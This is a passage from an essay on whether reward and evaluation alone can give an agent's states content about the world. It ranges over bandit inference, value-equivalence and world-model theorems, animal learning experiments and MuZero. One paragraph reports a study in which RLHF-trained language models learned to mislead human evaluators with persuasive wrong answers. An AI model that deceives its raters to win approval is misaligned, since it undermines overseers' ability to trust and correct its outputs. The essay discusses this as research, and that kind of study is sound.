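Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such a model understands or knows anything, and evaluation is only part of their argument. The information about mountains comes from the text, and the model learned most of it by predicting words, which is a form of instructive feedback. Human rankings add a standard by which the model's states can be right or wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière even suggest that evaluation is sometimes unnecessary. A network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board, perhaps because tracking the board was the best way to predict the moves.

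Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that human feedback selects for the wrong thing, namely text that satisfies the rater. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry whatever anyone thinks of it, but a language model never encounters the mountain it describes. A rater compares the model's answer with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. Her beliefs may be about the world, but training the model to satisfy her doesn't give it her connection to the world.

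An experiment shows that the difference between truth and approval has practical effects. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. Other models were rewarded only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' mistaken approvals increased much less than under the imperfect reward.

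Frogs make mistakes too, and Coelho Mollo and Millière rightly say that a state can represent something and often be wrong, as when a nervous animal flees from predators that aren't there. But this doesn't answer Cojocariu's point, which is about what training selected the states for. If training rewards persuasive falsehoods as much as truths, the states that produce the falsehoods have done what training selected them to do.

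The objection is therefore most serious where raters can't check an answer. Where they can, a state that tracks the facts also helps the model win approval, and training may have kept it for that reason. A single model might then have some states that are about capital cities and others that are only about what sounds convincing. The objection also has less force against rewards that don't depend on anyone's beliefs, such as a program's test results or the taste of Silver and Sutton's cake. Cojocariu would still deny that such rewards are enough, because he thinks a real connection to the world develops from an organism's own encounters with things that matter to it.

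Another response is to stop making representation depend on history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that what a state in an AI system represents depends on what people now use the system for. Roman builders knew nothing about the minerals that made their concrete last in seawater, but the minerals had a function because the builders wanted concrete that lasted. Similarly, a part of a chatbot could have the function of tracking facts because people use the chatbot to answer factual questions. This might connect the chatbot to the world, but through people's use of it rather than through evaluation. The account also wouldn't cover the mussel, because nobody uses the mussel for anything.

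### What would settle the matter

The two kinds of account partly address different questions. A frog's cells could represent flies even if the frog had no idea of a fly as something that exists even when unseen. So the history of a nerve signal can't settle whether evaluation could give an agent that idea.

But the accounts differ on whether selection is enough to make a state about a lasting thing rather than about the next feeling. In a summary on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory should distinguish representation from mere correlation, explain error, and help predict what happens when someone intervenes on a state. One reader, Wojciech Kryszak, replied that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. If the theory applies as easily to a heating controller as to a frog, we learn very little about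 an agent by calling one of its states a representation.

An experiment on the limpet, or on a program built like it, could separate the possibilities. Spot 2 lies between spot 1, on its left, and spot 3, on its right. The limpet might have learned two unconnected facts, that a step right from spot 1 brings 7 and that a step left from spot 3 brings 7. Or it might have one record of spot 2 that it uses for both routes. Suppose it arrives from the left, grazes until the spot yields only 2, and leaves the way it came. An experimenter then carries it to spot 3 and lets it feel enough of its surroundings to work out where it is. If it still steps left as though expecting a 7, its states are about what follows each step. If it expects a 2, it has treated the two routes as leading to the same thing, and has allowed for a change there that it never felt when arriving from spot 3.

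If an agent trained only by evaluation passed many tests of this kind, defenders of the demanding account would have to say what it still lacked. They could correctly say that it had never considered that the spot exists when nobody is there, but they would then need to show that this missing thought affects how the agent deals with the spot. If such agents always failed, even after long training, it would be more reasonable to conclude that their states were about future feelings, whatever had caused such feelings in the past.

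## How much of the world a stream of rewards can determine

Whatever makes a nerve signal about the tide, the signal can track the tide only if the mussel's feelings carry enough information about it. Probability theory provides a way to measure how much information a stream of rewards carries. Depending on how the rewards relate to the states that produce them, the stream can carry anywhere from almost no information to enough to describe the environment fully.

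### Two levers

An agent can pull one of two levers. It remembers which levers it has pulled, and after each pull it receives a reward of 1 or 0 and no other input. One lever gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls, and the other on 20%. After each pull, the levers have a 10% chance of swapping probabilities.

Suppose that the agent knows these rules but not which lever is good, so it starts at even odds. It pulls the left lever, which pays off. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, weights each possibility by how strongly it predicted the result:

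- Left is good and pays off: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- Left is bad and pays off anyway: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

The first possibility makes up 0.40 of the total of 0.50, so the probability that left is good rises to 0.80. But the levers may have swapped before the next pull. Left is good on that pull if it was good and stayed good (0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72), or if it was bad and became good (0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02), so the probability is now 0.74.

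The agent pulls left again and gets nothing. A good lever fails 20% of the time, so the probability that left was good and failed is 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.148. A bad lever fails 80% of the time, so the probability that left was bad and failed is 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.208. The probability that left was good therefore falls to 0.148 ÷ 0.356, or about 0.42. After another possible swap it is about 0.43, so the agent should now try the right lever.

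A much simpler creature, which repeats whatever has just worked and changes levers after every failure, would also pull the right-hand lever at this point. The two differ after a longer run. If left has paid off twice in a row, the agent's confidence in it before the third pull is about 0.84. If that pull fails, its confidence falls only to about 0.55, even allowing for another swap, so it tries left again, while the simpler creature would switch. Even an endless run of payoffs would not raise the agent's confidence before a pull above about 0.87, because the levers might have just swapped.

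So an agent whose only input is evaluative signals can keep a well-founded estimate of a hidden state. A mussel could estimate the tide in the same way. But the lever agent knew from the start that there were two possible arrangements, how often each lever produced a reward in each, and how often the arrangements swapped. The rewards only shifted probability between these two arrangements.

### Learning the rules as well

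Rewards can also teach an agent some of the rules of its environment. In *Regime Switching Bandits*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied agents that see only their rewards while a hidden state changes. Their algorithm is given the number of levers and hidden states, but it has to learn the payoff rates and the chances that the state will change. For part of the time, it pulls levers at random and records which results tend to occur together over three consecutive pulls.

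The two levers show why such records are informative. If the agent always pulls left, the lever pays off half the time, as a fair coin would. But two consecutive pulls both pay off 32.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a coin, because a good lever tends to stay good. For pulls two trials apart, the figure is 30.8%, so the excess over 25% shrinks from 7.2 to about 5.8 percentage points, or 0.8 times its earlier size.

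That factor is the chance that the levers stay as they are minus the chance that they swap (0.9 − 0.1), so the agent can work out that they swap 10% of the time. It can then recover the payoff rates. Dividing 0.072 by 0.8 gives 0.09, the square of 0.3, and the two rates lie 0.3 above and 0.3 below the average of 0.5. (This shortcut relies on there being two states that are equally likely to change into each other. The general method needs the three-pull records.)

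Zhou and colleagues' guarantee that the estimates will become accurate depends on two main conditions, both of which the lever example meets. First, the present hidden state must help predict the next one. If the tide changed at random from step to step, the mussel could not use its last feeling to predict the next tide. Second, no hidden state's average payoffs across the levers can be a weighted combination of the other states' payoffs, so two levers allow at most two hidden states.

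The algorithm's designers still specify how many hidden states there are. The algorithm learns only what rewards each state yields and how often each state changes to another.

### Worlds that rewards cannot tell apart

Two worlds are indistinguishable to an agent if, whatever it does, every possible sequence of rewards has the same probability in both. Under Bayes's rule, evidence changes the odds between two worlds only if it is more probable in one than in the other. Suppose the agent thinks a gear is three times as likely to be swapping the levers as a person behind the panel is. If the gear and the person would swap them equally often, the agent should still think the gear three times as likely after a million pulls.

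There are endless worlds of this kind. In one, the panel has a lamp that changes colour without affecting the payoffs. In another, both levers always work equally well, and the change is in the agent's body, where sensitivity to payoffs moves between its left and right arms. An agent could reasonably prefer the simplest of these worlds, but that preference would have to come from what it started with.

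An agent can sometimes tell apart worlds that have the same average rewards. Two levers that each paid off on the toss of a coin would have the same averages as the swapping levers but would produce fewer long runs of the same result. An agent could detect this difference if it remembered sequences of rewards, but not if it stored only an average for each lever. What it can learn also depends on which levers it pulls. If it never pulls the right-hand lever, it can't find out whether that lever improves when the left-hand one gets worse.

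Sighted agents face the same kind of limit. They can't distinguish between two worlds that would look the same whatever they did, such as an ordinary world and one in which they are brains in vats. But rewards usually leave many more worlds indistinguishable than sight does.

### Reward as a disguised sensor

A single number can carry a great deal of information, even a photograph if it has enough digits. Suppose an engineer builds a robot to look after a fish tank and gives it a reward of 0.81735. The first digit after the decimal point, 8, indicates how well the fish are doing. The next two give the water temperature, 17 degrees, and the last two give the salt content, 35 grams per litre. The robot would learn as much from this reward as from a thermometer and a salt meter, provided that it could register every digit and didn't average the reward with earlier ones.

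This reward is contrived, but ordinary rewards can also reveal things that an agent's other senses miss. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) discusses a robot that moves along a corridor, picking up a load at one end and dropping it at the other. The robot can't observe whether it is carrying anything. It receives a reward for loading only if it was empty, and for unloading only if it was full. If it noticed its rewards, it could work out whether it had a load. Baisero and Amato also prove that an agent's expectations about everything it will observe do not always determine what rewards it should expect.

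In the standard theory of agents with limited observation, rewards rank behaviour by how well it solves a task, and the agent generally doesn't get to treat them as clues about its environment. Engineers often supply rewards in training and withdraw them afterwards, so an agent that relied on those clues would then perform badly. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, nevertheless recommend using them. When they let agents use rewards to update their estimates of the hidden state, the agents found solutions faster, and sometimes better ones, on several standard test problems.

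In the lever example, rewards carry little information because they are coarse, not because they evaluate. Suppose that a lamp replaces the payoff. It lights up 80% of the time when the agent pulls the good lever and 20% of the time when the agent pulls the bad one, and the agent doesn't care whether it lights. A *bit* is the amount of information that settles a yes-or-no question at even odds. The first pull provides about 0.28 bits about which lever is good, whether the result is a payoff or a flash of light.

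The fact that the signal is evaluative does affect which differences it leaves out. A signal that reflects only how good things are must have the same value in equally good states. If water that is too salty harms a fish exactly as much as water that is too fresh, a purely evaluative signal can't distinguish them, however many decimal places it has. The engineer's reward could do so only because its later digits had nothing to do with how well the fish were doing. An agent with a purely evaluative signal would have to tell them apart by what happened next, as the limpet did with the spots that felt the same.

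### Models that agree about value

Agents that plan use a model of their environment, which predicts the expected rewards and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues asked how accurate this model has to be if the agent uses it only to calculate values.

Each calculation starts from a policy and an assignment of numbers to states. For every state, it adds the reward expected from following the policy for one step to the number expected for the next state, usually discounted for delay. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and assignments, if each of these calculations gives the same result under both models.

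For example, suppose a ferry leaves a harbour for one of three islands, to which an agent assigns the numbers 10, 6 and 2. The ferry always goes to the second island, so the trip is worth 6 (ignoring any reward on the way and any discount). A false model in which it goes to the first island half the time and the third the other half also makes the trip worth 6, as does any other model that gives those two islands equal chances. If a second assignment gives 1 to the second island and 0 to the others, the trip is worth 1 under the true model and 0 under the half-and-half model. Only the true model gives the right value for the trip under both assignments.

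Grimm and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Adding policies and assignments can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models, and enough of them leave only the true model. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 state-action pairs. Each pair has ten next-state probabilities that must add up to 1, so nine of them are free, and a model of the environment's transitions has 360 free numbers in total. With four policies that together cover every action in every state, five independent assignments leave at most 200 free numbers, and ten leave none.

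The theorem does not show that evaluations alone can determine an environment completely, because it allows any assignment of values, including the one that gives 1 to the second island and 0 to the rest. Calculating with that assignment is the same as finding how likely the ferry is to go there. These numbers are values only in name, and they convey descriptive information, as the digits in the fish tank reward do. The theorem also takes the list of states as given.

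An agent that pursues a single reward has far fewer numbers to check its model against. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) restricted the calculations to genuine value functions, the long-run total reward that each policy would actually bring. In general, more than one model gives the right totals for every possible policy. Such a model can be completely wrong about how a part of the state behaves if that part never affects the totals, such as the background of an image.

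Such a model is good enough for choosing actions, since a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Grimm and colleagues argue that MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, can be understood as searching for models of roughly this kind.

If the weed on the mussel's rock changes colour without affecting the mussel, the mussel could not work out the weed's colour even from perfect knowledge of value. This would not make its decisions any worse. But if it began to eat weed, and only the red kind was nourishing, the model that had been perfect for its old task would be useless for the new one.

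### What one optimal policy reveals

Someone who watches an agent do well can infer something about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out exactly how much for an observer who knows how rewarding each state is but not what any action leads to, and who treats all possible environments as equally likely. Learning which policy would earn the most reward in the long run gives this observer *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is the number of states and *m* is the number of actions. The result holds for any reward that is not the same in every state.

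Specifying one of 4 actions for each of 10 states takes 10 × 2 = 20 bits. The environment's transition probabilities include 360 free numbers, so even one bit about each would take 360 bits.

The proof is short in outline:

1. A policy here is a list of one action for each state, so there are *m*ⁿ possible policies. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576.
2. Almost every environment has exactly one best policy. Ties are possible, but they require the chances to balance exactly, and the environments in which they do take up no volume in the space of all environments.
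3. Every policy is best in an equally large share of environments. Take an environment in which policy A is best, and any other policy B. Wherever the two choose differently, exchange the effects of their actions, as if someone had swapped the labels on two buttons. Policy B now does exactly what A did before, so B is best in the new environment. Exchanging labels pairs each environment in which A is best with one in which B is best, and it preserves volume.
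4. The policies therefore divide the possible environments into *m*ⁿ equal parts. Learning which policy is best picks out one part, and this provides log(*m*ⁿ) = *n* log *m* bits.

The total is the same for any observer who initially treats the action labels as interchangeable. An observer who already suspected that the first button was usually best would learn less on average.

The 20 bits are two for each of the ten states, enough to pick the best of four actions. An observer with only the policy couldn't tell whether the best action leads straight to a reward or is just the least bad of four poor choices. Harwood and colleagues add that they make no claim about what form a model inside the agent would take, and the agent might be only a list of ten actions, one for each state.

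A memoryless mussel that observes no states has even fewer possible policies. It can either always open or always close, so its policy could provide at most one bit.

### What an agent with many goals must have learned

A list of actions for one reward leaves most of the environment undetermined, but an agent that can pursue many goals reveals more about it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered agents that receive a description of a goal and then act on it. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

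Suppose that for every goal up to depth *n*, an agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can question such an agent can then estimate the chance *P* that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If the true chance is 0.8 and the failure rate is 10%, an agent that can handle goals of depth 101 lets the questioner find the chance to within about 0.06. At depth 10,001, the error is at most about 0.006. For rare events, even a small error can be large relative to the event's chance, so an agent can be quite capable without having learned much about unlikely outcomes.

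The questioner gets these estimates by offering either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a gate 70% of the time, and a robot has to press it ten times. To succeed, the robot must either raise its left arm first and have the gate open at most *r* times, or raise its right arm first and have the gate open more than *r* times. It can't influence how often the gate opens, so it should raise the arm that matches the more likely outcome.

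When *r* is 6, the gate has about a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so the robot raises its right arm. When *r* is 7, the gate has about a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so it raises its left. The questioner sees the switch at 7 and estimates the chance as 7 out of 10. A less reliable robot might switch slightly too early or too late, which is why the error depends on the failure rate.

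Agents with narrow goals need not have learned any of this. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve in the next step, its policy puts no useful limit on any of the chances. An agent that wants the gate open now only has to know which of two buttons is more likely to open it. It would press the same button whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

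In an experiment, the researchers generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and gave an agent increasing amounts of experience in it. As the agent became able to handle deeper goals, the model they extracted from its choices became more accurate, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This happened even though the agent always failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

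The theorem supports part of the "reward is enough" hypothesis, because it shows that an agent needs information about its environment to succeed at a wide enough range of tasks. But Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes the state of its environment at every step, as do Harwood and colleagues, so neither result shows that rewards alone could supply that information. The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent without explaining how it became so, and the agent in the experiment learned from records of states and actions. Richens and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about what such an agent knows.

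### Agents that cannot see the state

Two later papers drop the assumption that agents observe the state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved a similar theorem for agents that sometimes choose at random and may observe the state only partly or not at all. The theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that always tossed a coin between the two options would have at least half the best possible chance of success at any either-or goal of this kind. With a limit of one half, that agent would count as competent, although its choices would carry no information about the environment.

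Surprisingly, an agent could see nothing and still have to contain a model of its environment. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can move at random after its first action, because it will eventually press the button ten times. Only the first action, which commits it to one outcome or the other, requires any knowledge of the gate. The goals concern the true state of the gate, so the agent can achieve one without finding out that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the gate.

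The theorem doesn't explain how an agent that can't see would learn which first action to take, but it could learn this from rewards. Suppose the agent receives each goal as a meaningless label, and a judge who can see the gate rewards it whenever it achieves the goal. By trial and error, it could learn to start with its right arm for label 16 and its left for label 17. An engineer who knew what the labels meant could then work out from these choices how often the gate opens. All of that information would have reached the agent through its rewards, but the agent would have only a list of labels and first moves, with nothing to indicate that the labels had to do with a gate.

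*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids goals about unseen states by having agents bet on their own future observations. The agents need to do well only on average. Even perfect yes-or-no bets reveal too little, because an agent will bet on an event whether its probability is 64% or 90%. Nayebi therefore also lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the bet to a 55% lottery, but a 65% lottery to the bet, treats the event's probability as between 55% and 65%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that always chooses correctly, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points.

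Nayebi also proves that an agent can't do well at such bets if its memory doesn't distinguish between histories that call for opposite, confident bets, even when those histories end with the same observation.

These theorems allow any kind of observation, including rewards, so they apply to an agent like the one with the levers, as long as it can also understand the bets. After its first payoff, the probability that left will pay off again is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 64%, and an agent that bets well at many different odds must contain information from which an observer could recover that figure. But the figure is only a prediction about rewards. Nayebi notes that different hidden processes can produce identical observable behaviour, and that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. The agent could bet as well as possible on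 the levers without containing any information about whether a gear or a person swaps them.

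## Experiments on what animals, people and machines learn from reward

The agent with two levers knew the rules and calculated perfectly. Psychologists have tested whether people and animals draw similar conclusions from success and failure. They hide a fact from the subject, make the rewards depend on it, and watch what the subject does when the fact changes. Success and failure can be almost the only clue to the hidden fact, although the people, mice and monkeys in these experiments have working senses, unlike the mussel.

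### A picture that stops paying

Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty (2006), in *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Abstract State-Based Inference*, scanned the brains of 16 people who chose repeatedly between the same two abstract pictures. The correct picture won 25 cents on 70% of choices and lost 25 cents on the rest, while the other won on only 40%. After someone had chosen the correct picture four times in a row, the pictures had a one-in-four chance of swapping roles on each further trial, and nothing on the screen showed when they did.

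Each result was weak evidence. A loss was twice as likely with the wrong picture as with the right one (60% against 30%), so after one loss, a person who started at even odds should still have given her picture a one-in-three chance of being right. People nevertheless chose the correct picture on 61% of trials, and a program that applied Bayes's rule with the true odds did so on only 64%.

These scores don't show how people made their choices, because a simple learner, which keeps one estimate for each picture and corrects it after each result, would also abandon a picture that kept losing. A person who works out which picture is correct would differ from a simple learner in what they expect when they switch. Suppose a woman gave up picture B some time ago because it kept losing, and picture A has now started to lose. If she is a simple learner, her estimate for B is still low, because it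 changes only when she chooses B, so she switches without expecting much. If she is instead working out which picture is correct, she treats A's losses as evidence for B. When the chance that A is correct falls to a quarter, the chance that B is correct rises to three quarters, and she expects to win.

Hampton and colleagues looked for this difference in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is more active when a person expects a larger reward. After a loss, activity there fell if people stayed with the same picture and rose if they switched, before they saw the result of the new choice. A model that inferred which picture was correct also predicted people's choices better than the best of several simple learning models, even after a penalty for its extra adjustable parameters.

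So what happened with one picture changed what people expected from the other. They may not have thought about a hidden fact, though, because a learner that raised its estimate for one picture whenever it lowered its estimate for the other would show the same jump. Hampton and colleagues take no position on how the brain does it. But even that learner would need a rule that the two estimates move in opposite directions, which reflects how the task works.

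The experimenters told participants that reversals would happen at random times and had them practise beforehand, so they did not have to discover the rule from wins and losses alone. In the first round of practice, choosing the correct picture always won and choosing the other always lost, which made each reversal obvious. Like the lever agent, these people knew roughly how the payoffs worked and only had to keep track of which arrangement applied.

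### Two water ports

In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues (2020) put thirsty mice in a box with two ports, only one of which was active at a time. In the main version of the task, each nose poke into the active port had a 90% chance of giving the mouse a drop of water and a 30% chance of making the other port the active one. The inactive port never gave water.

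Because of that last rule, a single drop proves that the port was active when the mouse poked it, and nine more drops prove nothing further. A mouse that infers which port is active should therefore leave after the same number of failures whether it has just had one drop or ten, whereas a mouse that adds up how good a port has been should tolerate more failures after ten.

In the first three days of training, the 18 mice were more patient after more drops. By days 10 to 12, the number of drops no longer affected their patience, and they left too early on only about 2% of visits.

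In a harder version, in which both chances were 30%, Vertechi and colleagues looked at visits in which a mouse got exactly one drop. The mice were slightly more patient when the drop came after many failures than when it came at once. A mouse that adds up value should be less patient after the late drop, because the failures have already lowered the port's value. The drop seemed to cancel the effect of the earlier failures, as it should if it proves that the port is active.

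The mice also took account of how much a failure meant. Suppose that a mouse in the main version gets a drop and then fails on its next poke. There was a 70% chance that the port was still active, and an active port fails 10% of the time, which gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. There was a 30% chance that the port had become inactive, in which case failure was certain. The probability that it is now inactive is therefore 0.30 ÷ 0.37, or 81%. The same calculation gives very different answers in the other versions, and the patience of a second group of 20 mice varied accordingly:

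| Version | Chance that the active port pays | Chance of a switch | Probability that the port is inactive after one failure | Failures the mice tolerated, compared with the main version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 90% | 99% | 1.6 fewer |
| Main | 90% | 30% | 81% | – |
| Hard | 30% | 30% | 38% | 1.8 more |

In the hard version, a mouse needs three failures in a row to be as sure as it is after one failure in the main version. When a barrier between the ports made the journey longer, the mice put up with slightly more failures before leaving. The barrier made a wasted trip a greater loss, but it did not change what a failure meant.

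Vertechi and colleagues describe another way the mice could have done all this, which they consider much the same computation as inference. A mouse might keep a single value for each port, raise it to the maximum after any drop, and lower it after each failure by an amount it has learned suits the task. The comparison with inference is fair as a description of the behavior, but it leaves open whether the mouse's internal state is about the active port or only about coming water, because both kinds of state would lead to the same choices in this task. The same doubt arose about the mussel and the tide.

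The experiment does show that trained mice used rewards differently from untrained ones. The researchers briefly silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, in six trained mice. These mice then became more patient after more drops, as they had been at the start of training. Silencing a neighbouring region in other mice made them slower to leave but did not bring back this pattern. Monkeys may combine the two ways of using rewards. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* reports that male macaques in reversal tasks track changes in the hidden state as well as the values of their options.

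Twenty people played the same task as a video game, in which a witch shot at an enemy hiding behind one end of a castle wall. From the first session, they showed the pattern expected of inference, which the mice had taken about six days to show. But the experimenters had told the players that the enemy was always at one end or the other, and the game showed them the enemy each time they switched ends. Their speed is therefore poor evidence of what people can learn from hits and misses alone.

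The mice had no instructions, but they could see, smell and feel the box. They knew that there were two ports, which one they were at and when they had moved. They still had to learn how water depended on places, but they could already tell those places apart, whereas the mussel starts with no places to tell apart.

A drop of water is also more than an evaluative signal, since a mouse can feel and taste it. The mice could have learned just as much about the port from a small light, like the lamp that replaced the lever's payoff, but the light would have given them no reason to poke.

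### Rats that found no food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment that seemed to show that rats can learn about a place without being rewarded there. Hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found none until day 11.

The rats that found no food improved only a little. But the graph in Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* shows that on day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the third group did as well as the group that had been fed there all along. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had already learned the layout and now had a reason to use it. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

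A learner that relied only on reward and the simple rule for updating values would have improved much more slowly. When it first found food, only the last choice point would gain value. Each later rewarded run would extend that value back by one choice point, so the food would not affect the first turn until about the fourteenth rewarded run. Some learners are faster because they credit every turn of a run as soon as they find food, but after one run, such a learner would also have credited any wrong turns it made on day 11.

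*Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory psychology textbooks, counts it as an error to say that such experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, the psychologists' term for reward and similar consequences. A rat that reached the end without finding food may have been glad to get out of the maze, and the blind alleys may have been unpleasant. This weak reinforcement could have taught it the route, and the food could then have given it a reason to hurry. Tolman and Honzik also took two of the three groups from one study and the third from another.

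Even if the critics are right, a rat couldn't have learned that the fifth turn was to the left just from its relief at leaving the maze. It had to see or feel its way there. Weak rewards may explain why it remembered the turn.

Tolman later wrote that rats form "cognitive maps", and many psychologists have taken him to mean an inner representation of the maze. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that reading later psychology into Tolman's article badly distorts it. The day 12 runs show that the rats had learned something useful before they found food, but it need not have been an inner map.

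### A sound, a light and then food

*Sensory preconditioning* is a simpler way to test for learning without reward, because the animal takes no route that a stray reward could strengthen. An experimenter repeatedly plays a sound and then turns on a light, without giving food. Next she leaves out the sound and follows the light with food. Finally she plays the sound by itself. If the animal looks for food, it has linked the sound to food although the two have never occurred together.

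A simple value learner would fail this test. When the sound came before the light, the light had no value yet to pass back to the sound, and when the light later gained value, the sound was absent. The animal must therefore have learned, before either had any value, that the light follows the sound.

The sound might instead have gained value in the second stage, if the light reminded the animal of the sound. *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* gives evidence against this from a similar task. When people and mice heard the sound, activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, represented the visual cue that had followed it. The people and mice seem to have worked forward from the sound to the visual cue and then to the outcome, which they would not have needed to do if the sound had its own value.

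In 2017 Melissa Sharpe and colleagues found that dopamine neurons, best known for responding to unexpected reward, also play a part in learning that one cue follows another. Rats first learned that cue A was followed by cue X. The researchers then presented A together with a new cue, B, again followed by X. Rats normally learn little about B, because A already leads them to expect X. But when the researchers briefly stimulated the dopamine neurons as X began, the rats learned that B led to X. After the researchers had paired X with food, B alone sent these rats looking for food.

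This result suggests that the brain's reward system helps animals learn links even between neutral events, so it might appeal to someone who thinks all learning comes from evaluation. But a burst of dopamine doesn't specify which two events to link. The rats got that information through their eyes and ears, and the burst affected whether they learned from it. The burst also came when nothing good had happened, so in this experiment it may have been a signal of surprise rather than an evaluation.

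### Whether curiosity is a reward

A simple reply to all these experiments is that animals enjoy finding things out. If a rat likes exploring, every new corner of the maze is a reward, so Tolman and Honzik's rats were rewarded even when they found no food there.

This reply makes the theory empty if "reward" means whatever caused the animal to learn. Every rat that learned would then count as rewarded, so no experiment could show that learning happens without reward. The reply has content only if its defenders define the reward of curiosity before looking at what the animal learned.

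Programmers have to define the reward, because a program needs a number. In one common method, the program predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its error. If rats were rewarded in the same way, they would spend the most time in the parts of a maze that they predict worst and lose interest in the parts they know. Experiments could show that this is false, so defining the reward this way makes the theory testable.

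The method also shows that such a reward needs to provide little of the instruction. The program calculates the error by comparing its prediction with an actual observation, and that observation is already instructive feedback. The reward only leads the program to places where it will get more of this feedback. If the mussel were curious in this way, it could only be curious about its own feelings. It might learn faster by opening its shell when it was least sure how opening would feel, but it would still learn only about better and worse.

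Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 artificial drives of this general kind. Some rewarded a program for surprise or uncertainty, others for reaching situations it had seldom visited or for acting in ways that had clearly different results. In every case the program built a world model from its observations, in most cases by learning to reconstruct them. Keller and colleagues designed the comparison so that a drive could affect the model only through the experience it led the program to collect.

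The programs explored for a million steps in simulated bodies, or for five million in Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools. They explored and built their world models without using rewards for any task. A separate controller then learned each task by practising only inside the world model. When the programs received the positions of their simulated joints, many of these controllers did as well as programs that had trained on the tasks from the start. In Craftax, which requires longer plans, the best controller reached 51% of the performance of programs trained that way.

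Drives based on curiosity did best overall, while many of the others were no better than random exploration in Craftax. The best results after further practice came from a drive that rewards a program for finding things that are new compared with both its recent experience and its whole history. After half a million steps of practice at the task, a program with that drive scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for a program that started from scratch. The second program would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

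Like Tolman and Honzik's third group, these programs learned about a place before anyone rewarded them for a task there. Their success makes the curiosity reply more credible as a claim about what drives learning. It also fits Condillac's account of the apples, in which pleasure directs the learning and the senses supply its content. But Keller and colleagues designed their programs to divide learning this way, so their results can't show whether reward could also have taught the content of a world model.

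### MuZero's model of what matters

MuZero comes closer to testing that. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a program that sees the board or screen but does not have to predict what it will look like next. Its model has three parts:

1. The first part turns what the program sees into an internal state, which is a large set of numbers.
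2. The second part takes an internal state and a possible move, and calculates the reward for the move and the next internal state.
3. The third part takes any internal state and predicts which moves are promising and how much reward will follow in total.

With these parts, MuZero can try out long sequences of moves without making them. It searches through many such sequences before each real move.

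The training program takes five moves from recorded play and runs the model forward through them. It compares the predicted rewards with the actual ones, the predicted totals with what followed, and the moves the model rated promising with those that MuZero's search favoured. It adjusts all three parts of the model together to reduce the errors. It never compares the internal state with the real board five moves later, so the internal state can leave out anything that doesn't help with these three predictions.

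This model therefore learns almost entirely from evaluation. One of its three targets is a set of moves, which resembles instruction, but the moves come from MuZero's own search, which relies on its predictions of reward. MuZero still needs to observe the real board before every search, so its model only has to work forward from that position.

MuZero planned without the rules of Go, which AlphaZero had built in, and played slightly better. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's planning was as good as planning with the real rules even when both programs had ten seconds per move, about a hundred times what MuZero had used in training. MuZero also beat the previous best Atari program, which had no model to plan with, in 42 of 57 games, though extra planning helped it much less in Atari than in Go.

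### The model on unfamiliar ground

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons for caution about concluding that MuZero worked out the rules of Go from rewards. The researchers trained 80 MuZero agents on three simpler games: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. They gave each agent's model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the total the sequence would actually bring.

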